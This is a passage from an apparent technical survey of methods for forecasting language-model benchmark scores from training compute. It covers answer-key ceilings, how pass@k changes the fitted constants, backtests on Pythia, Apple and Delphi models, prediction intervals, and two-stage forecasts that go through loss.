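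If wrong answer keys are the only reason for a ceiling, ignoring them usually causes only a small bias. Suppose 5% of the problems are faulty and the others follow -ln Q = 1.5 · C^(-0.25). A power law without a ceiling, fitted to the scores at relative compute 1, 10 and 100, predicts 84% at 10,000, compared with a true rate of 82%. At 1,000,000 it predicts 94%, compared with 91%. The error matters most near the top of the scale, where a forecast above 95% would be wrong however large the model became.

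A better option, where someone has checked the benchmark, is to set E from the count of faulty problems instead of estimating it from the scores. With E known, the law is a straight line again:

ln(-ln Q - E) = ln A - α · ln C

With E fixed by the assumed ceiling, the forecaster fits only two constants, as when E = 0. If a run scores above that ceiling, subtracting E from its negative log score gives a negative number, which has no logarithm. This would suggest that the count of faulty problems is too high or that the model was lucky. On multiple-choice tests, E has to come from the ceiling on chance-corrected accuracy. If scores on individual problems are available for every model, removing the faulty problems is better than estimating E.

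Fitting E freely makes sense when the runs cover several orders of magnitude and the largest ones are visibly levelling off. Krajewski and colleagues consider it most useful when the target model is expected to come near the maximum score. If the best small model scores 20% on a benchmark, a reasonable default is to forecast with E = 0 and again with the highest E that seems plausible. The difference between the two forecasts is more informative than a fitted E would be.

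A ceiling caused by the training recipe is harder to account for, because inspecting the benchmark won't reveal it and a developer can remove it by changing the data. A forecast for one fixed recipe should include such a ceiling if it exists, but only larger runs with that recipe can show that it does.

### How the number of attempts changes E and α

For generated answers, the fitted constants also depend on k, the number of attempts at each problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the compute law to GSM8K separately for many values of k, E fell from about 2 at k = 1 to about 0 by k = 100, leaving a pure power law.

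The exponent at least doubled at the same time on every reading of the paper, although the reported values are inconsistent. The text says it rose from 0.120 to 0.325. One figure caption gives 0.325 at k = 100, another gives about 0.15 at k = 1 and about 0.3 at k = 10,000, and a later comparison with MATH gives about 0.38 at k = 10,000. The most likely values are 0.12 for one attempt, 0.325 for 100 attempts and 0.38 for 10,000.

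Arithmetic alone can produce an increase of this size. Suppose every problem is equally hard, and ten times the compute raises the single-attempt success rate from 0.01% to 0.1%. Then -ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.125. For pass@100, the success rates are 1.0% and 9.5%, so -ln Q falls from 4.61 to 2.35, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.29. When successes are rare, allowing a hundred attempts multiplies the success rate by almost a hundred, which subtracts nearly ln 100 from both values of -ln Q. This increases the ratio between them, and therefore the exponent.

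A larger exponent at high k therefore doesn't mean that the models learn faster.

E falls as k increases because a model that solves a problem only occasionally will almost certainly solve it at least once in many attempts. If unlimited compute gave a success rate of 13.5% on every problem, E would be about 2 for single attempts. With a hundred attempts, pass@100 would be 1 - 0.865^100, which is practically 1, so E would be practically 0.

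There is a limit to how fast E can fall. For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest when all the problems are equally hard, because extra success on a problem adds less and less to its pass@k. This gives a bound:

ceiling for k attempts ≤ 1 - (1 - ceiling for one attempt)^k

The law in parameters and tokens has a single-attempt ceiling of 2.1%, so its ceiling for a hundred attempts can be at most 88%, and its E at k = 100 must be at least 0.13. In the paper's text, E reaches zero at about k = 300, which satisfies this bound. In a figure caption, it reaches zero by about k = 100, which narrowly violates it. Because each k is fitted separately, the ceilings can be inconsistent with each other, and the bound is a quick way to catch fits where they are.

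#### What remains at large k

In principle, comparing E at different values of k can help identify its cause. If the models can solve every problem but make occasional mistakes, E should approach zero as k grows. If some problems are impossible for them, E should stay above zero for every k.

On MATH, the set of competition problems, Schaeffer and colleagues found that E was still about 0.45 at k = 10,000, which implies a ceiling of 64%. Taken literally, a Pythia model of any size would fail to solve 36% of the problems in ten thousand attempts. They attribute the difference from GSM8K to the greater difficulty of MATH. That is plausible, but hard problems are not necessarily impossible. Those that become solvable only at much higher compute raise the fitted E as if they were permanent failures, as in the example with an easy and a hard half.

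The paper also reports a steeper exponent on MATH at k = 10,000, about 0.58, and attributes it to greater room for improvement. Part of the difference could come from E, since a fit with a higher E generally needs a higher α to follow the same points. Comparing the exponents with E fixed at the same value on both benchmarks would help separate the two explanations.

An E of zero at large k is also weak evidence that the answer keys are correct. If the key for a problem contains a wrong number that the model produces once in a thousand attempts, the model gets credit in almost every set of 10,000 attempts, so repeated sampling can hide the error.

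#### Why averages follow a power law in k

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, February 2025) examined a related puzzle. Earlier research had found that, for a fixed model, the negative log of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts. On any single problem, however, the negative log of the success rate, -ln(pass@k), should fall exponentially. If the model solves the problem with probability p in each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 - p)^k, which is nearly equal to -ln(pass@k) once it is small.

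The explanation is the distribution of p across the problems. After k attempts, most of the problems still unsolved are those with p below roughly 1/k. Their number determines how quickly the average failure rate falls. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems is c · p^(h-1), where c and h are positive constants. For large k, (1 - p)^k is close to exp(-kp) for the problems that matter, and the average failure rate is

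∫ exp(-kp) · c · p^(h-1) dp ≈ c · Γ(h) · k^(-h)

Γ is the gamma function, whose value here is constant for a given h. The average therefore follows a power law with exponent h, even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, only a distribution with this shape near zero can make the average follow such a power law.

For example, suppose the density is 0.3 · p^(-0.7) for p from 0 to 1, so that h = 0.3. The average failure rate is 22.5% after 100 attempts and 5.7% after 10,000. A problem with p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of being unsolved after 100 attempts and virtually none after 10,000. The remaining failures come from problems with far lower values of p. Someone who stopped at 100 attempts might mistake the 22.5% for a permanent limit.

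The researchers checked the account against existing data from seven Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and seven chat models on 159 harmful requests, where success meant getting the model to comply. On individual problems and requests, -ln(pass@k) fell exponentially, as predicted. Most of the averages followed power laws, and the measured distributions of p had the required pile-up near zero.

The exception, the chat model Llama 3 8B, supports the explanation. Its average fell faster than a power law. Every request had succeeded at least once within the sampling budget, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the decline.

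This also suggests a way to predict pass@k at large k with less sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculated pass@k from it, instead of fitting a line to pass@k. They report that this reduced the relative error in the exponent about tenfold, or equivalently required two to four orders of magnitude less sampling. The comparison used simulated data, for which the true exponent was known. On real data with plenty of samples, the two methods agreed closely for the Pythia models and less closely for the chat models.

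The same reasoning complicates an explanation in the later Pythia study. Schaeffer and colleagues describe E on GSM8K as falling roughly exponentially with k, in line with the exponential fall in the chance that a problem stays unsolved. That holds for a single problem, but it holds for the benchmark average only if unlimited compute would leave few extremely hard problems. If it left a heavy tail of them, E would fall as a power law in k. E on GSM8K is already near zero by k = 100, so the fits cover too narrow a range to settle which description is right.

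#### A single formula for compute and attempts

Fitting a separate curve for each k gives a forecaster many constants to estimate. Krajewski and colleagues instead use the formula in C and k described earlier, which covers both at once. Undoing its outer logarithm gives

-ln Q = (A / C^α) · k^(b + g · ln C)

For a fixed model, this formula is a power law in k, as the heavy-tail account predicts. The power law is steeper for models with more compute, so g is negative. For a fixed k, the formula is the compute law with E = 0 and an exponent of α - g · ln k. Because g is negative, the exponent increases with k here too.

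In the Apple formula, every tenfold rise in k adds the same amount to the exponent. The Pythia fits on GSM8K do not show this pattern. On the most likely reading of the values, the exponent rose by about 0.2 between k = 1 and k = 100 but by only about 0.06 between k = 100 and k = 10,000. The comparison is imperfect because E also changed in the first interval, and the formula has no E.

On HumanEval, the team fitted the formula to runs with less than 6 × 10^21 FLOP and values of k up to 32, then tested it on the remaining data. The mean absolute error was 1.1 percentage points on the fitted data and 2.8 on the rest, which is good accuracy for a formula with four constants. The 2.8-point average combines larger models with larger values of k, so readers can't tell from it which was harder to predict.

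The theoretical motivation in the paper's appendix is weaker than this result. It assumes one success rate q for all problems and replaces pass@k with a lower bound, kq · exp(-kq). When q is 0.1 and k is 100, the bound is 0.0005, while pass@100 is above 0.9999. If all problems had the same success rate, failures would also fall exponentially in k, not as a power law. A spread of difficulties with many very hard problems explains the formula better.

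Because the formula has no irreducible term, it predicts that a model will solve every problem given enough attempts, as long as the exponent of k is negative. The formula's forecasts will be too high at large k if the benchmark has problems the model can never solve or answer keys it can never match.

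## Testing the forecast on models left out of the fit

Because a forecast can't be checked until the model exists, forecasters test their method with a backtest on an existing model. They predict that model's success rate using only models trained with less compute, then compare the prediction with the measured score.

### How a backtest works

The forecaster first picks the target, usually the existing model with the most compute, and sets a compute cap well below it. The next step is to fit the compute law to the runs under the cap, put the target's compute into the fitted formula and record the error. Then the forecaster raises the cap, refits from scratch and repeats. The resulting series of errors shows how close to the target the small runs must come before the forecast is any good. Schaeffer and colleagues measure the error on the scale of the law itself:

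relative error = |predicted (-ln Q) - measured (-ln Q)| / measured (-ln Q)

Every choice that depends on the data, such as a score cutoff or whether to include the irreducible term E, must be based only on the runs under the cap. A developer can apply the same test before a real training run by holding back the largest pilot models from the fit. Zhao and Ren recommend this for loss curves, along with repeating runs with different seeds.

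A close fit to all the runs is not a substitute, because the fit has already used the score it is supposed to predict. On the earlier benchmark with one easy and one hard problem, a straight line through all four runs explained 93% of the variance. A backtest with the fourth run as the target looks much worse:

| Runs in the fit | Forecast success rate | True success rate | Relative error in -ln Q |
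|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 57% | 70% | 60% |
| First three | 63% | 70% | 33% |

Both forecasts are too low, which suggests that the curve has the wrong shape. The signs of the errors are therefore worth keeping, but the formula above discards them by taking absolute values.

The same thing happens with real models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* includes a test on checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of training steps explained more than 90% of the variance in the early HellaSwag scores but missed the final score by 10.5 percentage points. In one comparison by Krajewski and colleagues, the broken neural scaling law had a smaller typical error than the compute law on the fitted runs (0.7 points against 1.1) but a larger error on the held-out runs (2.0 against 1.5).

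### Converting the errors

Researchers report errors in different units, so their results are hard to compare directly. For small errors the conversion is

error in Q ≈ relative error in -ln Q × Q × (-ln Q)

The table shows what an error of 10% in -ln Q, in either direction, does to the success rate.

| True success rate | Forecasts with a 10% error in -ln Q |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% to 3.0% |
| 10% | 7.9% to 12.6% |
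| 50% | 46.7% to 53.6% |
| 90% | 89.1% to 91.0% |
| 98% | 97.8% to 98.2% |

At a 50% success rate, the error is about 3.5 points, close to its maximum. At 2%, it is less than one point in either direction, but the highest forecast is more than twice the lowest. This spread hardly matters for a benchmark table, but it could matter a lot to someone estimating how often a model will succeed at a rare and dangerous task.

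### The Pythia test

Schaeffer and colleagues predicted the pass@k of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on 128 GSM8K problems. For k = 1 and k = 100, the forecasts became reliable, and the relative error stayed near 0.1, once the fit included checkpoints within about two orders of magnitude of that model's 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP. A 1-billion-parameter model reaches one-hundredth of that compute after training on 36 billion tokens. When the fit used only checkpoints with less compute, the errors were larger, and the fitted values of E, A and α changed considerably as the compute limit for checkpoints rose. They approached their final values only when that limit was within 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target model's compute.

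For k = 10,000, the fit needed checkpoints trained with at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute, and Schaeffer and colleagues say only that the remaining relative error was below 1. Even a large relative error in -ln Q has little effect on the predicted success rate here, because with that many attempts the models solve nearly all the problems and -ln Q is tiny. If the true rate were 98%, a relative error of 0.5 would shift the prediction by about one percentage point.

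A relative error of 0.1 for single attempts is easier to judge against a baseline that assumes no change from a smaller model. The curve fitted to all the checkpoints gives a -ln Q of 4.09 for the target and 5.63 for a model with a hundredth of its compute, so reusing the smaller model's value as the forecast would be off by 38%. Reusing the value for a model with a tenth of the compute would be off by 16%. The compute law is therefore clearly better than the baseline when forecasting across a factor of 100 in compute, and less clearly better across a factor of 10.

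The error also stopped falling as the cap came closer to the target. Much of the remaining error therefore probably comes from the target's own distance from the curve, not from extrapolating too far. The compute law doesn't account for the checkpoints' very different token-to-parameter ratios, and each measured score contains noise.

There is only one target model, so if it happened to score unusually high or low, every error in the series would be affected. The highest caps also include earlier checkpoints from the target's own training run. The 12-billion-parameter model had used half of its final compute after 150 billion tokens, and predicting the rest of the run from there hardly tests the forecast. The results at a cap of one-hundredth are more informative.

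The exponent α was steadier on MATH, settling over about three orders of magnitude of compute. Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why, but mention the difficulty of the problems and their distance from the training data as possible reasons. A steady exponent is encouraging, but an accurate forecast also requires E to settle, and on MATH E stays well above zero even at k = 10,000.

All of this evidence comes from one model family. Schaeffer and colleagues call the compute law brittle and say it is reliable over only one or two orders of magnitude in their setting. They leave open whether training models specifically for such a test or sampling more would improve the forecasts.

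### The Apple test

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the compute law, without E, to runs that used between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the results of runs above that upper limit. They give the longest extrapolation as 6.7 times, but their largest run used 3.77 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 6.3 times the limit. Their list of runs contains ten models above the limit with the right token-to-parameter ratio. Four of them used less than twice the limit, and the geometric mean for all ten was about three times the limit.

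The mean absolute error was 2.0 percentage points for the compute law and 2.5 for the broken law. The last column of the table below gives the compute law's approximate error in -ln Q, the measure used for Pythia. The calculation uses average scores inferred from the published absolute and relative errors, and chance-corrected accuracy for the multiple-choice tests.

| Benchmark | Compute law (points) | Broken law (points) | Compute law, error in -ln Q |
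|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.51 | 0.45 | 7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.68 | 1.55 | 2% |
| WinoGrande | 1.19 | 3.63 | 7% |
| PIQA | 1.51 | 0.87 | 10% |
| LBPP | 1.54 | 0.66 | 6% |
| WebQS | 1.66 | 0.33 | 5% |
| HumanEval | 1.71 | 2.93 | 5% |
| ARC-Easy | 1.86 | 5.55 | 10% |
| LAMBADA | 2.58 | 0.43 | 12% |
| TriviaQA | 2.59 | 4.24 | 7% |
| HellaSwag | 2.98 | 1.73 | 17% |
| GSM8K | 5.59 | 8.07 | 18% |
| Average | 2.03 | 2.54 | 9% |

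SciQ, a set of science questions, has the smallest error in points, partly because the large models score about 93% on it, which leaves little room for a miss. Its error in -ln Q is unremarkable. LBPP has the largest error relative to the score, 13.4%, because the models solve only about a ninth of its problems. GSM8K has the largest error both in points and in -ln Q. Even there the law was useful, because a forecast of no change would have missed by about 15 points. On the curve fitted to all the runs, the success rate rises from 39% at the cap to an average of 54% for the held-out models.

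The average error of 9% in -ln Q is close to the 10% for Pythia, though Apple's extrapolations were much shorter. The two errors are only roughly comparable, because the Pythia models scored far lower on GSM8K and their test included repeated attempts as well as single ones.

The broken law had the lower error on six of the twelve benchmarks. On three where its advantage was clearest, PIQA, HellaSwag and WebQS, adding an irreducible term to the compute law also helped noticeably, probably because scores were flattening and the plain compute law could not curve enough to match them. However, the broken law's errors were less consistent, ranging from 0.33 to 8.07 points. The two fits also used different runs, so the comparison reflects the fitting procedures as well as the formulas. Krajewski and colleagues required scores at least five points above chance for the compute law, but used any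 score above chance for the broken law, except on LBPP, where they required two points.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to other benchmarks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) collected existing data on pretraining loss and task performance and found that only 39% of cases closely fit a linear trend after transformation. They did not test predictions from compute, but their result is a reason not to treat Apple's twelve benchmarks as typical.

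### When the small models have too little to show

Krajewski and colleagues repeated their test with compute caps from 6 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^22 FLOP. They counted a forecast as successful if its mean relative error was below 10%, and estimated the cap at which success became more likely than failure for each benchmark. The compute law was the most robust method, closely followed by the broken law. The necessary cap depended on the task, and fits with lower caps could fail badly.

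Under the 10% criterion, a forecast can pass with a larger error in percentage points than one that fails. With the cap at 6 × 10^21 FLOP, GSM8K passes at 9.7% with an error of 5.6 points, while LBPP fails with an error of 1.5 points. Raising the cap also both adds better models to the fit and shortens the distance to the held-out ones. A cleaner test would keep that distance constant, for example by predicting each run from those with at most a tenth of its compute.

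*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts made from small models that have almost no successes. It uses Delphi, a series of models trained at twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. All the models below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, and the largest model scored 25.9%. A sigmoid (a symmetric S-shaped curve) in log compute, fitted to the models with up to 10^20 FLOP, predicted a score for the largest model that was 13 points too low. Including models up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points, even though the largest model used just ten times that much compute. When fitted to only the three smallest models, the sigmoid predicted too high a score.

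The compute law would have had the same problem as this curve. Scores that stay around 1% give a -ln Q of about 4.6 with no usable slope, and Apple's rule that scores must be five points above chance would have excluded every model below 10^22 FLOP. The scale at which a benchmark becomes predictable also depends on the models. Apple's fitted curve gives 46% on GSM8K at 10^22 FLOP, probably in large part because a tenth of the training data was mathematical reasoning.

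van Adrichem and colleagues deliberately selected cases in which some models score near zero, so a 12-point miss is not a typical error. Their remedy was to make the benchmark easier by degrees. In the version that worked best on Delphi, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each token the tested model produced, by an adjustable amount. The researchers fitted one curve to compute and the amount of help together, then set the help to zero to forecast the ordinary score. Using only models with up to 10^20 FLOP, they came within 3 points of the score at 10^23.

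That is a thousandfold extrapolation on an ordinary benchmark, but to only one model. The method also needs a written solution to every problem and a suitable stronger model. Its accuracy depended on repeated training runs. Averaged over nine choices of which models to fit, the error was 3.3 points with up to three random seeds per compute budget and 10.2 points with one. Plain forecasts from one run per budget probably suffer from the same noise.

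### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The main tests appear to disagree about how far one can extrapolate:

| Test | Score predicted | Distance in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Average log pass rate on selected HumanEval problems | About 1,000 times | Very small on the published plot |
| Pythia | pass@k on GSM8K, k = 1 and 100 | About 100 times | About 10% of -ln Q |
| OLMo-3-7B | Ten multiple-choice benchmarks | About 18 times | 5.5 points |
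| Delphi, without help | GSM8K | 10 times | 12 points |
| Apple | Twelve benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points |

The results are compatible because the Pythia forecasts stopped being reliable at a distance of roughly a hundredfold, while Apple's 6.7 is only the distance in its main test. The lowest cap in the appendix was about 600 times below the largest run, and Krajewski and colleagues report that the compute law's absolute error stayed relatively low at all caps on most benchmarks.

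OpenAI extrapolated the furthest, but its kind of score was the easiest to predict. Selecting and grouping the problems removed the zeros and much of the mixing of easy and hard problems that bends the curve of an ordinary average. OpenAI could also control how its small models were trained, while Schaeffer and colleagues had to use checkpoints that others had saved for other purposes.

The OLMo forecast differs again, because the model stayed the same size throughout. The researchers fitted checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted the score after 1.4 million steps. The errors ranged from almost zero on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, to 12.9 points on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Only the number of tokens grows in a single run, so the model's fixed size can slow its improvement, and the result is weak evidence of how a larger model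 would perform.

Even when the formula is right, a small error in the fitted exponent causes a larger forecast error at greater distances. Suppose E = 0 and the curve is exactly right at the largest small run, but the exponent is off by 0.02. At d times that run's compute, -ln Q is off by a factor of d^0.02, an error of about 4% at 6.7 times, 10% at 100 times and 15% at 1,000 times. To stay within 10% over a thousandfold increase, the exponent would have to be right to within about 0.014. A fit to many runs with little noise can be that precise, but a fit to a few models scored on 164 problems usually can't.

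A rule such as "two orders of magnitude" therefore does not follow from the compute law, so it is better to backtest on one's own models, extrapolating as far as the planned forecast does.

### Averages are easier to predict than single benchmarks

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), an earlier backtest, tested how well compute predicts scores across models from different developers. It covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, on the BIG-bench collection and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Because the models had different token-to-parameter ratios, the researchers first estimated each model's loss from its size and training data. They then converted that loss into the compute an optimally trained model would need to reach it, and fitted a sigmoid to the scores.

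For aggregate scores, the mean absolute error over a tenfold extrapolation was 6 percentage points, and it grew with the length of the extrapolation. Errors on individual tasks varied much more. More than half were below 10%, but a minority were far larger, especially on tasks scored as multiple choice. The forecasts for single tasks still beat chance and a simple baseline that used each task's average. Epoch AI also found that a steep rise was hard to predict from weak models alone, a difficulty that later appeared with Delphi.

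Averages are easier to predict partly because errors on separate tasks cancel. If ten tasks have independent errors of equal size, the error of their average is smaller by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. An average also smooths out sudden rises that happen at different scales.

In a pilot study, Krajewski and colleagues averaged the chance-corrected scores on ten of their benchmarks and fitted the compute law to the result, with the usual cap of 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The average error on the larger models was 1.16 points. The separate forecasts for those ten benchmarks were off by about 2.2 points on average on the same corrected scale, so averaging roughly halved the error. If the errors had been fully independent, averaging would have reduced the error to about 0.8 points. The benchmarks therefore probably shared some of their error, as would happen if several curves overshot because they had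 no ceiling.

The average covers ten of the twelve benchmarks. It excludes LBPP, because that benchmark gives a signal only at a large scale, and GSM8K, which had the largest error. An average over all twelve might have been harder to predict. A good forecast of the average is also little help for predicting a single skill, since an error on one benchmark shifts the average of ten by only a tenth as much.

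### Stating a prediction interval

A prediction interval should show where the target model's measured score will probably fall. Many published intervals cover only the uncertainty in the fitted curve and leave out the scatter of individual models around it. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), for example, derives 95% intervals from the uncertainty in the fitted constants. Bryant and Liu object for the same reason to using a plain bootstrap of the curve as a prediction interval for loss.

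One recommended method is conformal prediction, which sets the width of the interval from errors on models left out of the fit. For the compute law, the forecaster can run n backtests at about the same distance as the real forecast, record each absolute error in ln(-ln Q), and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, the margin is the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This requires at least nine backtests, and with exactly nine the margin is the largest error. An 80% interval requires at least four.

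Suppose the forecast is 60% and the margin is 0.2. Then -ln Q is 0.511. Multiplying this by exp(0.2) and exp(-0.2) gives 0.624 and 0.418, so the interval runs from 54% to 66%. On a multiple-choice test, the forecaster does this calculation with chance-corrected accuracy, then converts both ends of the interval back to raw accuracy.

The method's guarantee holds only if the new error and the old ones were all equally likely to be the largest. Bryant and Liu therefore choose calibration models that lie along the direction of the extrapolation. But the target is still larger than every model in the backtests, and backtests that reuse the same small runs are not independent. If scores start to level off just above the tested range, the interval will be too narrow.

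Counting how often intervals contain the result shows whether they have the right width. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tests two neural networks that forecast accuracy. Their bands from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained 74.6% and 77.6% of the results instead of the expected 80%, so they were slightly too narrow. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nearly all of its 95% intervals for public leaderboard scores contained the observed score. The widths of these intervals varied greatly between benchmarks, mainly because some scores are inherently less predictable, so using one margin for every benchmark would be a mistake. A small count is weak evidence, because even if intervals cover only 80% of results, all ten in a set of ten will contain their results about 11% of the time.

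A forecast can also give a range of compute instead of a range of scores. In 2023 Epoch AI projected that models would pass 80% on BIG-bench, its figure for human performance, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a roughly 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This form is useful for estimating when a capability will arrive. In either form, forecasters should report the benchmark, the number of attempts, the training recipe, how far the forecast extends beyond the largest run in the fit, and whether the interval covers the model's measured score or only the curve.

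Neither Schaeffer and colleagues nor Krajewski and colleagues give calibrated prediction intervals. Their average errors can't replace such intervals, because Apple's error on GSM8K was almost three times its average of 2.0 points.

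## Forecasting directly from compute or through an intermediate measure

The compute law forecasts the success rate directly from compute, in one fitted step. A two-stage forecast first predicts an intermediate measure, usually a loss, from compute, and then predicts the success rate from that measure. The intermediate step is useful because loss falls steadily with compute even in models too weak to solve any problems, so a two-stage forecast can use small runs that a direct forecast can't.

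### How a two-stage forecast works

The forecaster fits two curves. The loss curve relates compute to the loss L:

L = E_L + A_L / C^a

The link relates the loss to the success rate. It is often a sigmoid:

Q = g + (h - g) / (1 + exp(s · (L - M)))

Here g is the success rate of a very weak model, usually the guessing rate, and h is the highest rate possible under the link. M is the loss at which the curve is halfway between g and h, and s sets the curve's steepness. L can be the loss on general text or on the benchmark's correct answers. The second is closer to the task, but it requires a written answer to every problem.

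Gadre and colleagues used an exponential link instead, which amounts to

Q = u + v · exp(-wL)

With this link, the two approaches can be equivalent. If u is the guessing rate, the chance-corrected accuracy is proportional to exp(-wL), so its negative logarithm is wL plus a constant. Substituting the loss curve gives a constant plus w · A_L / C^a, which is the compute law with the same exponent as the loss curve. If every benchmark used the same general loss, all the benchmarks would have the same exponent. Apple's fitted exponent for GSM8K was more than twice the one for HumanEval, so one exponential link to general loss is probably too rigid, although fixing E at zero also affects those exponents.

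### Llama 3, Gadre and the model ladders

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-stage forecast of its 405-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Meta first fitted a curve relating compute to the loss on the correct answer, using small models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP, and extended it to 3.8 × 10^25. It then fitted a sigmoid relating that loss to the benchmark score, using the small models and its older Llama 2 models, some of which had used far more compute. Because the Llama 2 models covered much of the sigmoid, only the loss curve had to be extrapolated across the whole gap in compute, which was more than a thousandfold. The forecast was slightly below the finished model's score.

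In the same year, Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error rate on 17 benchmarks for two models, using experiments that took a twentieth of the compute. Their forecasts of the average were within a few percent of the measured error rate, but those for single benchmarks could be much further off.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast accuracy on individual benchmarks. They trained a ladder, a set of small models that increase in size and training length by regular steps. They predicted the loss on correct answers from parameters and tokens, then predicted accuracy from that loss. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The ladder used about 1% as much compute as the targets. The forecasts for both models were within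 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice benchmarks, and the average error on four others was 6.9 points.

These methods suit tests in which the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Krajewski and colleagues object that the right intermediate measure is not obvious when a model has to write a program or produce an exact answer.

### Apple's comparison

Krajewski and colleagues also ran two-stage forecasts on their own models, with the loss on correct answers as the intermediate measure. They tried a sigmoid link and a linear one. They used the same split between small and large runs as in their main test.

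| Method | Mean relative error, larger models | Mean absolute error, larger models (points) | Variance explained, fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute law | 1.96% | 1.5 | 98.6% |
| Broken law | 2.71% | 2.0 | 99.3% |
| Two-stage, sigmoid | 6.35% | 4.7 | 97.4% |
| Two-stage, straight line | 6.67% | 4.4 | 94.3% |

The team writes that two-stage curves often fit the training range better but extrapolate worse. A plot for ARC-Challenge shows one such case, in which the sigmoid version fits better than the broken law. On average, however, both two-stage versions fitted the small runs worse than either direct law, so part of their disadvantage was present before any extrapolation.

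#### Compounding errors

The team's explanation is that the link amplifies errors in the loss forecast and adds its own. Suppose the true link on a four-option test has g = 0.25, h = 1, s = 8 and M = 0.90, and the target model's true loss is 0.80.

| Forecast loss | Fitted M | Forecast success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (correct) | 0.90 (correct) | 76.7% |
| 0.82 | 0.90 | 74.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 74.1% |
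| 0.82 | 0.88 | 71.3% |
| 0.78 | 0.88 | 76.7% |

A 2.5% error in the loss throws the forecast off by 2.6 points, and a small error in the link throws it off by the same amount. Together they throw it off by 5.4 points, except in the last row, where their effects are opposite and cancel. If the two errors were independent, the typical combined error would be about 3.7 points. Compounding makes a two-stage forecast worse than a direct one only if the direct forecast's error is smaller than the combined error of the two steps. It may not be smaller, because a direct law is fitted to noisy success rates, while a loss curve is fitted to a much smoother quantity.

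The sigmoid linking loss on C4 to accuracy seems to have fit Apple's data well. Its typical fitting error was between 0.2 and 1.5 points on the five benchmarks that the comparison seems to cover, much less than the 4.7-point error of the sigmoid forecasts. Most of the forecast error may therefore have come from the loss curve, or the relationship between loss and accuracy may have changed beyond the fitted range. Separate errors for the two steps would have shown which explanation was right.

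#### How fair the comparison was

Krajewski and colleagues implemented the rival methods themselves, and researchers usually put more work into their own method. The ladder forecasts had an average error of at most about 4.5 points over all eight benchmarks when extrapolating roughly a hundredfold in compute. Krajewski and colleagues' two-stage versions had similar errors when extrapolating at most 6.7 times. The benchmarks and models differ, but this suggests that a more careful implementation could have done better.

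The table's results match averages over only five benchmarks (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), although the text describes them as averages over all the benchmarks and the caption does not name any. The compute law's relative errors average exactly 1.96% on those five, as in the table, but 4.72% on all twelve. The broken law's errors on the same five average 2.71%, which also matches the table.

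This selection doesn't obviously favour the direct law, because two-stage methods were designed for multiple-choice tests. But it excludes all the benchmarks with generated answers, including GSM8K and LBPP, on which the direct law had its largest relative errors. With only five benchmarks, one large error can also strongly affect the comparison. The straight-line version's errors had a standard deviation of 6.96 percentage points, so at least one relative error must have been above 12%.

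The short distance probably helped the direct law too. The small runs already scored well above chance, so an intermediate measure could add little. Two-stage methods should be most useful when success rates are too low to fit. But when Krajewski and colleagues repeated the comparison with lower compute caps, the two-stage versions needed a much higher cap than the direct law to keep the relative error below 10%.

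The comparison is good evidence that a direct forecast is enough for a short extrapolation on multiple-choice tests with one fixed training recipe, but weak evidence that two-stage forecasts are worse in general.

### The likelihood of a reference solution

For generated answers, Schaeffer and colleagues tried an intermediate measure that requires no sampling. Benchmarks such as GSM8K come with a written reference solution to each problem. The researchers computed the probability G that a model gives to these solutions, averaged over the problems, and fitted

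-ln Q = E + K · (-ln G)^κ

separately for each number of attempts k. On GSM8K this curve followed the Pythia checkpoints more closely than the compute law did. Its constants were also more stable: models about five orders of magnitude cheaper than the target were enough to settle them, compared with about two for the compute law.

Yet its forecasts of the 12-billion-parameter model were about as accurate as those of the other laws. Its error was slightly lower at small k and slightly higher at large k.

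A fit can have stable constants and still forecast with only ordinary accuracy. If all the models trained with less compute lie on one curve and the target's -ln Q is 10% above it, adding more of those models changes neither the curve nor the error. With the compute law, E and α may instead drift together while the forecast barely changes. Stable constants show that weak and strong models share a relationship, but the error also depends on how far the target happens to be from it.

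The tie is also less impressive than it looks, because this law needs the target model's G, which nobody can measure before the model exists. The backtest seems to have used the measured value. If so, this law used information from the finished model that the compute law did not, and still did no better overall.

A real forecast would have to predict G from compute, which makes it a two-stage forecast. Suppose -ln G = B / C^b. Substituting this gives

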